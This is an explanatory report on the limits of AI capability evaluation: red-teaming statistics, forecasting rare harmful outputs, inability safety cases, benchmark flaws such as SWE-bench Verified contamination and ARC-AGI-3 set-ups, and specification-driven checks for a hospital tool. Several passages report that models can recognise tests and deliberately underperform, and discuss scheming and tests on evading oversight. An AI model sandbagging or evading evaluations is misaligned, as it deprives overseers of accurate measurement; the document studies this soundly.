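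A red team's estimate mainly predicts what the same team would find if it kept testing, because its sessions are not a random sample of what users do. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only if testers know what the difference is.

In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme explains that the guarantees cover only faults that the testing tool can trigger and recognise. If a low battery makes a phone app fail, a fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find the fault, however small its estimate becomes. The guarantees therefore hold against an attacker whose tools are no better than the tester's.

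A new scaffold for an AI model can produce behaviour that the old tests had practically no chance of producing, so the number of findings seen once under the old scaffold gives no information about that behaviour. Böhme's experiments include a mild example. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, the fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of the code's statements. A related formula predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because it adapts its inputs to what it has already found. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by far more than that when Glazunov and Brand gave it better tools.

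Böhme recounts an older argument, by the computer scientist John Rushby, against extrapolating from software tests at all. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict the rest because its behaviour changes smoothly with its load, but software can behave quite differently on two nearly identical inputs. Böhme correctly replies that the newer statistical methods do not assume smoothness. They do assume random sampling, however, and changing the elicitation method breaks that assumption.

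### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers who know which behaviour worries them can try to predict how often it will appear at a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring how close each test query came to producing the behaviour:

1. Collect queries aimed at one behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
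2. For each query, measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the answer shows the behaviour. The researchers can often read this from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, even if that answer never appears.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
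5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

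Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated 72% of the time.

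The forecasts assume that queries after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to a model and that users find new applications for it. They also checked the method only up to 1,000 times the sample size, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries.

### The case that evaluations give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no amount of testing by current methods can establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, mainly because testers have no principled way of knowing whether they have elicited its best performance. As evidence, they cite the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime. They add that a model may learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task could acquire the missing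 skills during use. Testers can also overlook a danger because no human has thought of it. A language model also trained on genetic data, for example, might identify new biological threats.

Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse, where testers need to consider only what other people could get the model to do. Testers can have advantages over those people, such as fine-tuning or access to a version without safety training, but only while the developer keeps the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to get more out of a model than amateurs could, but perhaps not more than governments could. They see no comparable limit on what testers must consider for a misaligned system acting by itself, because it might use its abilities better than any tester could. Joe Needham and colleagues also found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*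 (2025) that models can often recognise a test, and a model that does so could deliberately underperform.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. They also claim that failing to find an ability is not, by itself, strong evidence that it is missing, but that depends on how likely the testers were to find it. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has some ability. If their methods would reveal an existing ability 90% of the time, a failed search lowers the chance to 2.4%. If their methods would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to 11%. The disagreement is about this detection rate, which nobody can measure directly for an unknown ability. Experiments with planted abilities provide an estimate, but it is probably too high.

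### What the evaluator can tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a limit that comes from the evaluator. He describes every evaluator and every model by the inputs it can tell apart. The result has two halves:

- If a model can make every distinction that its evaluator makes, it can pass any test the evaluator is able to grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. It can also behave exactly like a model that makes no finer distinctions than the evaluator does.
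- If a model confuses two inputs that need different answers, it must get at least one of them wrong.

An evaluator can identify a model that distinguishes too little, but a model that passes a test may be able to distinguish more than the test required.

In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem, with reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge looks only at the final answer. One model reads both parts and another reads only the answer, but both reply with a valid solution that has the same final answer as the input, so the judge cannot tell them apart. A third model misreads 8 as 3, so it gives the same reply to both and fails on one of them. Adding a second judge who checks the reasoning gives the first model a way to show that it can read the reasoning. But if that model keeps replying as before, the judges still cannot distinguish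 it from the model that reads only the answer.

The proof assumes that a model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, with no memory between questions and any randomness counted as part of the input. To be sure of catching a model that confuses two inputs, the evaluator has to test both, which in general means testing every input. The first half of the proof shows only that suitable replies exist. A real model would need information about how its evaluator sees the inputs and the ability to work out those replies. Mahran also distinguishes competence from the ability to tell inputs apart, since a program that only copies its input has that ability but can't solve any problems.

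Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. This is nearly true by definition, because no test of behaviour can distinguish two models that behave identically. For testers deciding where to spend their effort, the theorem implies that harder questions and richer scaffolds do not help if the judge cannot see the relevant difference, but a better judge or a record that the model cannot alter might. The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the model, or direct evidence from the model's internal workings where that evidence captures everything relevant.

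### Inability arguments

To release a model, developers usually don't need to show that it could never do something. They can make a weaker claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), call the simplest kind an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Arthur Goemans and colleagues provide a template for making this kind of argument about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* (2024). The developer lists the ways a model could increase the risk of cyberattacks, chooses test tasks to represent each one, specifies the test conditions, and connects the results to the overall claim.

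Such an argument is most convincing when the claim is narrow and the tests go well beyond it. An invented example might look like this:

| Part of the claim | What the developer claims | How testers leave a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Up to five criminals without specialist training | Experienced security specialists run the tests |
| Access | The public service, without the weights | They use a version that does not refuse, and fine-tune it |
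| Budget | $10,000 per target | They spend $100,000 |
| Harm | Taking over a fully patched company network | They start with easier networks that have known flaws |
| Period | The next six months | They test again after three months, or when a much better scaffold appears |

If the model fails even the easier tasks under these conditions, the developer can reasonably argue that the criminals would fail too. This claim is about what certain people can get from the model by a certain date, and testing can support it much better than a claim that the model lacks the ability.

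Each margin rests on an assumption. Starting with easier networks helps only if the model finds the same networks easy as people do, which isn't always true. Barnett and Thiergart similarly doubt that milder warning signs will always appear before a dangerous ability. Ten times an ordinary test budget would have been far too little for the attack on HAWK. The table also covers only one threat, so the developer needs another argument for every other actor and harm.

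Capability may also grow within the period that a claim of inability covers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine this among other problems in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They note that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that developers do not currently provide one. They started from an inability argument about scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, which Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Phuong and colleagues argued that a model that fails a set of tests on evading oversight and reasoning about its own situation almost certainly could not cause severe harm by scheming.

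Developers should also distinguish inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives one sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and another that training makes the model refuse. Refusals in tests do not support the first claim. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends testing a model both with and without its safeguards. If the version without safeguards shows no dangerous ability, that supports an inability argument. If only the version with safeguards shows none, the developer is relying on the safeguards and has to show that attackers cannot get around them.

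Inability arguments also become harder to make as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected developers of more powerful systems to rely increasingly on other arguments, such as that their controls are effective or that the model is trustworthy. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous ability, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not shown that the model had crossed it.

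## Can benchmark scores serve as acceptance criteria?

To decide whether a model such as Claude Opus 4 has crossed a capability threshold, a developer has to turn the threshold into tests. Many of those tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Like a requirement, a benchmark often exists before the model does and gives a definite result. Whether it can serve as a requirement depends on where the tasks come from and what the score means.

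### How benchmarks come to stand in for requirements

OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. Rival developers report scores on many of the same tests, so a company choosing an assistant can compare them directly.

Benchmarks also became part of safety decisions early on. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from old bug reports in real software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete such tasks unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

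A team derives an acceptance criterion from somebody's need and fixes it before building the product. Suppose a law firm wants a model to find termination clauses in contracts and can tolerate one miss in 200. The firm needs to test the model on 600 contracts of the kind it handles, each with such a clause. If the model misses none, the firm can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the miss rate is below 0.5%. A score of 92% on a public law benchmark can't replace this test, because somebody else chose the tasks, the score averages over many kinds of question, and nobody has justified 92% as the passing score.

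Building towards a requirement is normal engineering. The car engineers were supposed to design the drive system to meet R-7. A benchmark's tasks, by contrast, are only a sample of the ability people care about, and a developer who trains on them, or on very similar tasks, can raise the score without raising the ability as much.

### Thresholds for listed dangers

Safety frameworks come closer to acceptance criteria because they start from a harm that the developer wants to prevent. A developer lists capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that the resulting tests "focus on whether a model has any of the prespecified capabilities". It describes three common kinds:

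- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an earlier one. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer already considered safe enough to release, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous.
- A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as carrying out laboratory procedures.
- A threat simulation has novices work through a large part of a realistic scenario, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model helps.

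The first kind requires the fewest resources and relies most on benchmarks. It works only if the scores track the dangerous ability and can still distinguish between models. The forum acknowledges that some new abilities, such as operating a computer, may need a separate assessment even when a model looks weaker on the usual tests.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. A low score on a well-chosen test is some evidence that a model is below a threshold, but a top score may only mean that the test was too easy. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule it out. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold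 mainly on the basis of a survey, in which none of 16 staff members thought it could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

The people who do the work are reasonable judges of whether a model can do it. But they are judging their employer's model, and an outsider can't rerun the survey as they could a benchmark.

Outside evaluators can help, though the public may not see their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

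### Does a score measure what its name suggests?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) applies it to language models. The paper distinguishes between whether a test looks like a fair representation of the ability (face validity), whether its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity), and whether its results agree with other tests of the same ability, and only with those.

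Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers define the ability being tested, choose tasks and score answers. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or a lucky sample of questions.

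Agreement between tests is the easiest part to put into numbers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the latent factor model, in which an ability that nobody can observe partly determines each benchmark score:

xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is a model's score on benchmark j, f is its underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and eⱼ is everything else that affects the score. If researchers rescale all the quantities to the same spread, and the errors of two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between the two scores should be the product of their λ values. Two mathematics benchmarks with values of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. A strong correlation between tests meant to measure the same ability is called convergent validity. If both benchmarks correlate just as strongly with a test of French vocabulary,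 they lack discriminant validity, and researchers have no good reason to call the shared factor mathematical reasoning.

Strong models tend to do well at almost everything, so this second condition is hard to meet. The condition matters for safety because a biology benchmark that mostly reflects general ability could miss a model with an unusual strength in one dangerous area.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

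SWE-bench Verified shows that even a carefully made benchmark can go wrong. Each task gives the model a program's code and a description of a fault, and the model has to write a repair without seeing the tests used to check it. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI published the set. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

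OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

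The oracle was incomplete, in Barr and colleagues' terms, because it rejected correct answers. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the set, were faulty. If a model without inside knowledge could pass none of them, it could score at most about 84%, only 3 points above the record at the time.

Some models already knew details of the benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version in which that parameter first appeared. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce fixes or exact wording for some tasks, so they had probably seen those tasks in training.

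These two faults push scores in opposite directions, and by different amounts for different models, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found rarer and less severe contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A company that had required "at least 85% on SWE-bench Verified" in a contract would have been selecting partly for models that had seen the answers.

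### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning, took unusual care to avoid such faults. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the rules by acting. Every game is new, uses no words or cultural symbols, and has at least six levels. The developers ran up to a million steps of random play to make sure nobody could win the later levels by luck.

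They had reason to be careful about training data. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's code for colours, which they had not mentioned in the prompt.

The foundation also fixed a pass condition in advance, which most benchmarks lack. An AI system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it needs no more actions than humans do, on average, in private games that it sees for the first time. Human testers could solve every game. In March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reports scores below half a per cent. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's new model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra then reached 100% in November, but only with a special set-up, as Faisal (2026), in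 *ARC Prize 2026*, points out:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted set-up preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with the new settings, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first.

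The standard set-up is useful for comparing developers' models because it gives them all the same conditions. The adapted set-up is useful because it is closer to what a customer would get from a product built with OpenAI's recommended settings. The amount of reasoning that testers request affects the standard score far more than the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, whereas its adapted score was above 98% at both.

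Suppose a safety framework required extra precautions for any model scoring above 90%. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra triggered them would depend on which set-up the framework's writers meant. A usable criterion would have to name the set-up and the level of effort, just as the motor test bench fixed the conditions for measuring torque.

Constantin (2026) stresses the software around the model, but the title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates its role. Scores on the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. If that set-up stayed broadly comparable, the adapted software can't explain the rise.

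ARC-AGI-3 is still a poor acceptance test for most purposes. Winning its games isn't useful in itself, so a high score matters only as evidence of a broader ability, such as learning the rules of an unfamiliar situation. The foundation calls the gap it wants to measure a moving target and plans new versions as AI advances. A car company keeps its torque requirement after a motor meets it, but a benchmark designer who wants to track progress has to replace a test that every leading model passes. A threshold tied to such a test may therefore lose its meaning within months.

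### Abilities that are getting harder to measure

METR has tried to avoid this problem by using time horizons, a scale with no maximum. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, while AISI often uses 80%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

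Part of the difficulty is practical. As of January, the suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. With the same uncertainty, a model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours might really have one of 23 hours, so testers could not tell whether it had crossed a 16-hour threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

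The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder above that. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

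Most seriously, tasks with checkable answers may not represent the work that matters. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures for research work at OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from an index of general capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a gap in that direction fits METR's results on judgement.

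Errors in either direction are a problem for a safety threshold. The developer may impose safeguards too early if a benchmark overstates a model's abilities, or too late if models reach a dangerous level of judgement that no test can score.

### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks work well as regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one did, and many of these objections matter less for that purpose. If an update lowers a model's score on a fixed set of programming tasks from 80% to 70%, something has probably broken, and developers can investigate without having defined programming ability. They need to allow for chance, however. On 500 independent tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so two versions tested on separate samples would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 95% level. Developers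 can usually detect smaller changes by testing both versions on the same tasks.

Benchmark scores can also support limited comparisons between models. Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that a higher score is fair evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better it is. A one-point rise might make no practical difference, or it might mean that a model can do something transformative for the first time. A relative capability assessment needs only the order of the models, so it is easier to justify than a threshold, which requires fixing a particular point on the scale.

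A benchmark can also show that a model has an ability, since one genuine success is enough. Testers still have to check that the model did not remember the answer, as GPT-5.2 apparently did on SWE-bench Verified. NIST has begun a programme that should help with this problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will test models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that interpret images as well as text.

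Testers can learn more from a benchmark by reading what the model did, which makes the benchmark a starting point for exploratory testing. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 trying its games, along with the models' reasoning. It also noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for them.

### What NIST and the EU ask of evaluators

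NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, voluntary draft guidance published in January 2026. The draft covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Putting the objective first makes a benchmark more like an acceptance test, because evaluators have to say what they want to know before they see a score. NIST also warns that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective.

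Another NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark results and is partly meant for buyers. It concerns "generalized accuracy", which is how well a model would do on the wider range of questions that a benchmark samples, rather than on the benchmark's own questions. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST demonstrates a method that estimates both generalized accuracy and the difficulty of each question.

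An average can still hide differences that matter to a user. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers point NIST to their work on the reliability of AI agents. Two agents might both score 80%, one because it always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, and the other because it fails any task one time in five. A company could avoid using the first agent in its weak areas, but would have to check everything the second produced.

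Government institutes have also agreed on some common practices through NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement and evaluation. The network's best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) covers how to run an evaluation but not how to interpret the results, which is the step where evaluators would decide whether a score is acceptable.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define tiers of risk for their most advanced models and to explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. Companies must also evaluate their models with scientific rigor and make enough effort to draw out the models' abilities. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, which a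 fixed benchmark can't provide, to find unexpected abilities. But it sets no pass marks. Each company proposes its own tiers and chooses tests for them, so two developers could draw different conclusions from identical scores.

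## Can specifications be restored in the application built on a model?

Developers who sign the European code must propose their own risk tiers without knowing what each customer will do with their model. The customer knows much more about its own use. For example, a hospital that uses a model to read clinic letters knows who will rely on the result and how a mistake could hurt a patient, so it can write requirements for its tool and check that the tool meets them, even though nobody has written requirements for most of what the model can do.

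### A worked example: reading medicines from clinic letters

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists spend hours copying medication details from clinic letters into patients' records. The hospital wants a tool that lists each patient's current medicines, with dose and frequency, for a pharmacist to approve.

The team first asks how a wrong list could cause harm. Safety engineers often do this with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which prompts them with words for different kinds of deviation. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) lists omission, commission, "too much" and "other than". For the letters, these suggest a missing medicine, a medicine the patient has stopped taking, an excessive dose and the wrong drug. A team that thought only about wrong doses might have overlooked the missing medicine, because every entry in an incomplete list can be correct.

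In the team's design, the model reads a letter and fills in a record, ordinary code checks the record, and a pharmacist approves it. The model has no tools or internet access, and the code discards any output except a valid record or the words "out of scope".

| Written on the way down | Check on the way up | Condition for passing | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: an accurate list in less of the pharmacists' time | Four-week trial with pharmacists and new letters | Pharmacists save time and find the lists safe to use | Validation |
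| At most 1 wrong dose per 1,000 medicines | Comparison with answers that two pharmacists agreed on | At most 2 wrong doses in 6,300 medicines | Verification, by sampling |
| At most 1 missed medicine per 1,000 | Comparison using the same letters | At most 2 missed in 6,300 | Verification, by sampling |
| No record for other documents or requests | 600 invoices, adverts and requests for advice | "Out of scope" every time | Verification, by sampling |
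| Architecture: each field has a quotation from the letter | Code searches the letter for the quotation | Exact match in every record | Verification, by code |
| Detailed design: record format, drug names and units | Code checks each field | Every record is valid | Verification, by code |
| Plan for use: errors stay within the limits and the tool stays useful | Pharmacists recheck 100 random medicines a week and review complaints | Errors within the limits, no unmet need | Verification (errors) and validation (complaints) |

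The code can check every record and still pass a wrong one. Suppose a letter reads "methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets, take 10 mg once a week". The tool could report the dose as 2.5 mg, which is the strength of one tablet, in a valid format and with a genuine quotation from the letter. Only a comparison with the pharmacists' answers would reveal the mistake.

By the rule of three, finding no wrong dose among 3,000 medicines would also support the dose limit with 95% confidence. But a good tool that gets one dose in 5,000 wrong would fail that test 45% of the time. It would pass the larger test, which gives the same confidence, 87% of the time. Both calculations assume that errors are independent. One clinic's confusing template could cause many errors at once, so the sample should include letters from many clinics.

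A tool that passes all the verification checks can still fail the trial. Suppose some letters prescribe the steroid prednisolone at 30 mg a day, reducing by 5 mg each week. The record has room for only one dose, so the tool enters 30 mg, which matches the reference answers written by pharmacists. During the trial, a pharmacist notices that the patient would stay on the full dose. The tool met its requirements, as did the car that rolled backwards, so the hospital has to add a field for dose changes.

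Monitoring is better at finding large problems than small ones. If wrong doses rose to 2%, the weekly recheck would have an 87% chance of catching at least one wrong dose in the first week. If they rose to 0.2%, twice the limit, it would take five weeks on average to catch the first. The team can also count how many records the code rejects, since a sudden rise may mean that the model or the letters have changed.

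The hospital does not need to know whether the model can write browser exploits, because a user can't get an exploit out of the tool. The only free text in a record is a quotation that must already be in the letter.

### Precedents for components of unknown origin

Medical device manufacturers already use software whose development they know little about. The standard IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (IEC, 2015), calls it "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) summarises the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must specify what the device needs from the component, plan how to integrate and test it, analyse the risks, and track published faults and later changes, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the component's design.

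Stirbu and colleagues propose handling machine learning models from other companies in the same way, whether the device contains the model or calls it as an online service. They would also require the model's developer to document its data, algorithm and outputs in enough detail for the manufacturer to manage the risks. This is reasonable for a model that does one job, but developers of frontier models publish only summaries of their training data.

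The general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, is stricter about existing software that performs a safety function. Engineers can justify using such software by showing that its developer followed the standard, that long use has proved it reliable, or that a separate assessment makes up for what its development lacked. The argument from long use applies only to software with a restricted, specified function, which a general-purpose model does not have. These precedents therefore support checking a model's output with other components more than they support relying on the model itself for safety.

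ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, also lets engineers analyse a "safety element out of context", a component they assess before they know which vehicle will use it. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found this difficult even for an electric motor. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, put one on the rear axle, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all these arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

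A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as intended, for example when low sun stops a working camera from detecting a pedestrian. Engineers search for conditions that make the intended function dangerous, and they can narrow the search by limiting where the vehicle operates. Hollander describes how makers of self-driving cars first limit driving to particular areas, weather and times of day, then extend their tests and safety case before allowing more. The hospital could similarly begin with typed letters from one clinic.

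### Specifications as the missing link

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers need clear specifications to build reliable systems out of language models. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" serves as both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For the clinic letters, "list the current medicines" is a statement specification, and the checks in the table are the solution specification.

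According to Stoica and colleagues, engineers can use specifications to verify and debug a system, divide it into modules, reuse its parts and let it make decisions without human involvement. Carmakers can replace a faulty brake without redesigning the engine because they know what each part should do.

The evidence is a list of failures and comparisons with other branches of engineering, with no controlled experiment. A Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a recent-model car for $1, which a minimum-price rule could have prevented. A lawyer submitted a brief that cited invented cases, which a search of a case database would have exposed. These remedies are convincing because ordinary software can apply them. For harmful health advice, the proposed remedy is to specify rules for safe advice, but writing those rules is most of the problem. Stoica and colleagues also acknowledge that standard output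 formats describe the form of an answer more than its meaning, which is why the hospital's code accepted the tablet strength.

### VReAct: checks at every level of an agent's work

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes building the V-model into an AI agent so that checks run during every task. An ordinary ReAct agent, like those in Starace's comparison, plans its own work and decides when the result is good enough. VReAct has three levels of specification: the request, the plan and the individual steps. At each level, a separate check compares the agent's work with that level's specification, and ordinary code enforces the verdict. If a step fails, the agent repeats it, and if the results don't fit together, the agent makes a new plan. When it runs out of retries, it stops and reports which level failed.

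Most checks in the pilot are gates, which are fixed rules written in code. One gate checks that the answer to a "who" question is a person or organisation. An optional judge, another call to a language model, examines only work that has passed the gates.

Afoud and Wu tested the checks on steps and final answers, but not the one that compares combined results with the plan. They used five questions that each require four linked searches, and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

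| Version of the agent | Runs | Correct | Ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With gates | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| With gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| With gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Without checks, the agents continued until they reached a limit on steps or tokens. The gates accounted for eight of the nine corrections in the experiment and required no extra model calls.

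These results are weaker than they look. Afoud and Wu report that the second round with gates alone exactly repeated the first, so 8 out of 10 means four questions out of five. They report the same for gates with a planner, but that version succeeded once in ten runs, which is impossible if the two rounds were identical. All the versions with gates also had separate controls that stopped the agent from repeating an identical search, and these alone might have kept it from getting stuck in a loop. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this problem and draw no statistical conclusions. The pilot suggests a simple way to make a weak agent stop, but it is too small to show that the V-model makes agents more accurate.

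One failure shows why the untested check might matter. The agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a continent's eastern coast for England. It correctly found a birthplace in Mexico, which it needed to identify the continent, but then named the wrong navigator. Its next planned step was to find who had explored the coast of "the region" it had just found, although it had found a person. It answered James Cook. Every step passed because every result had the right form and came from a retrieved text. A rule comparing the type of each result with the type the next step needed could have caught the mistake.

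### Physical systems that contain foundation models

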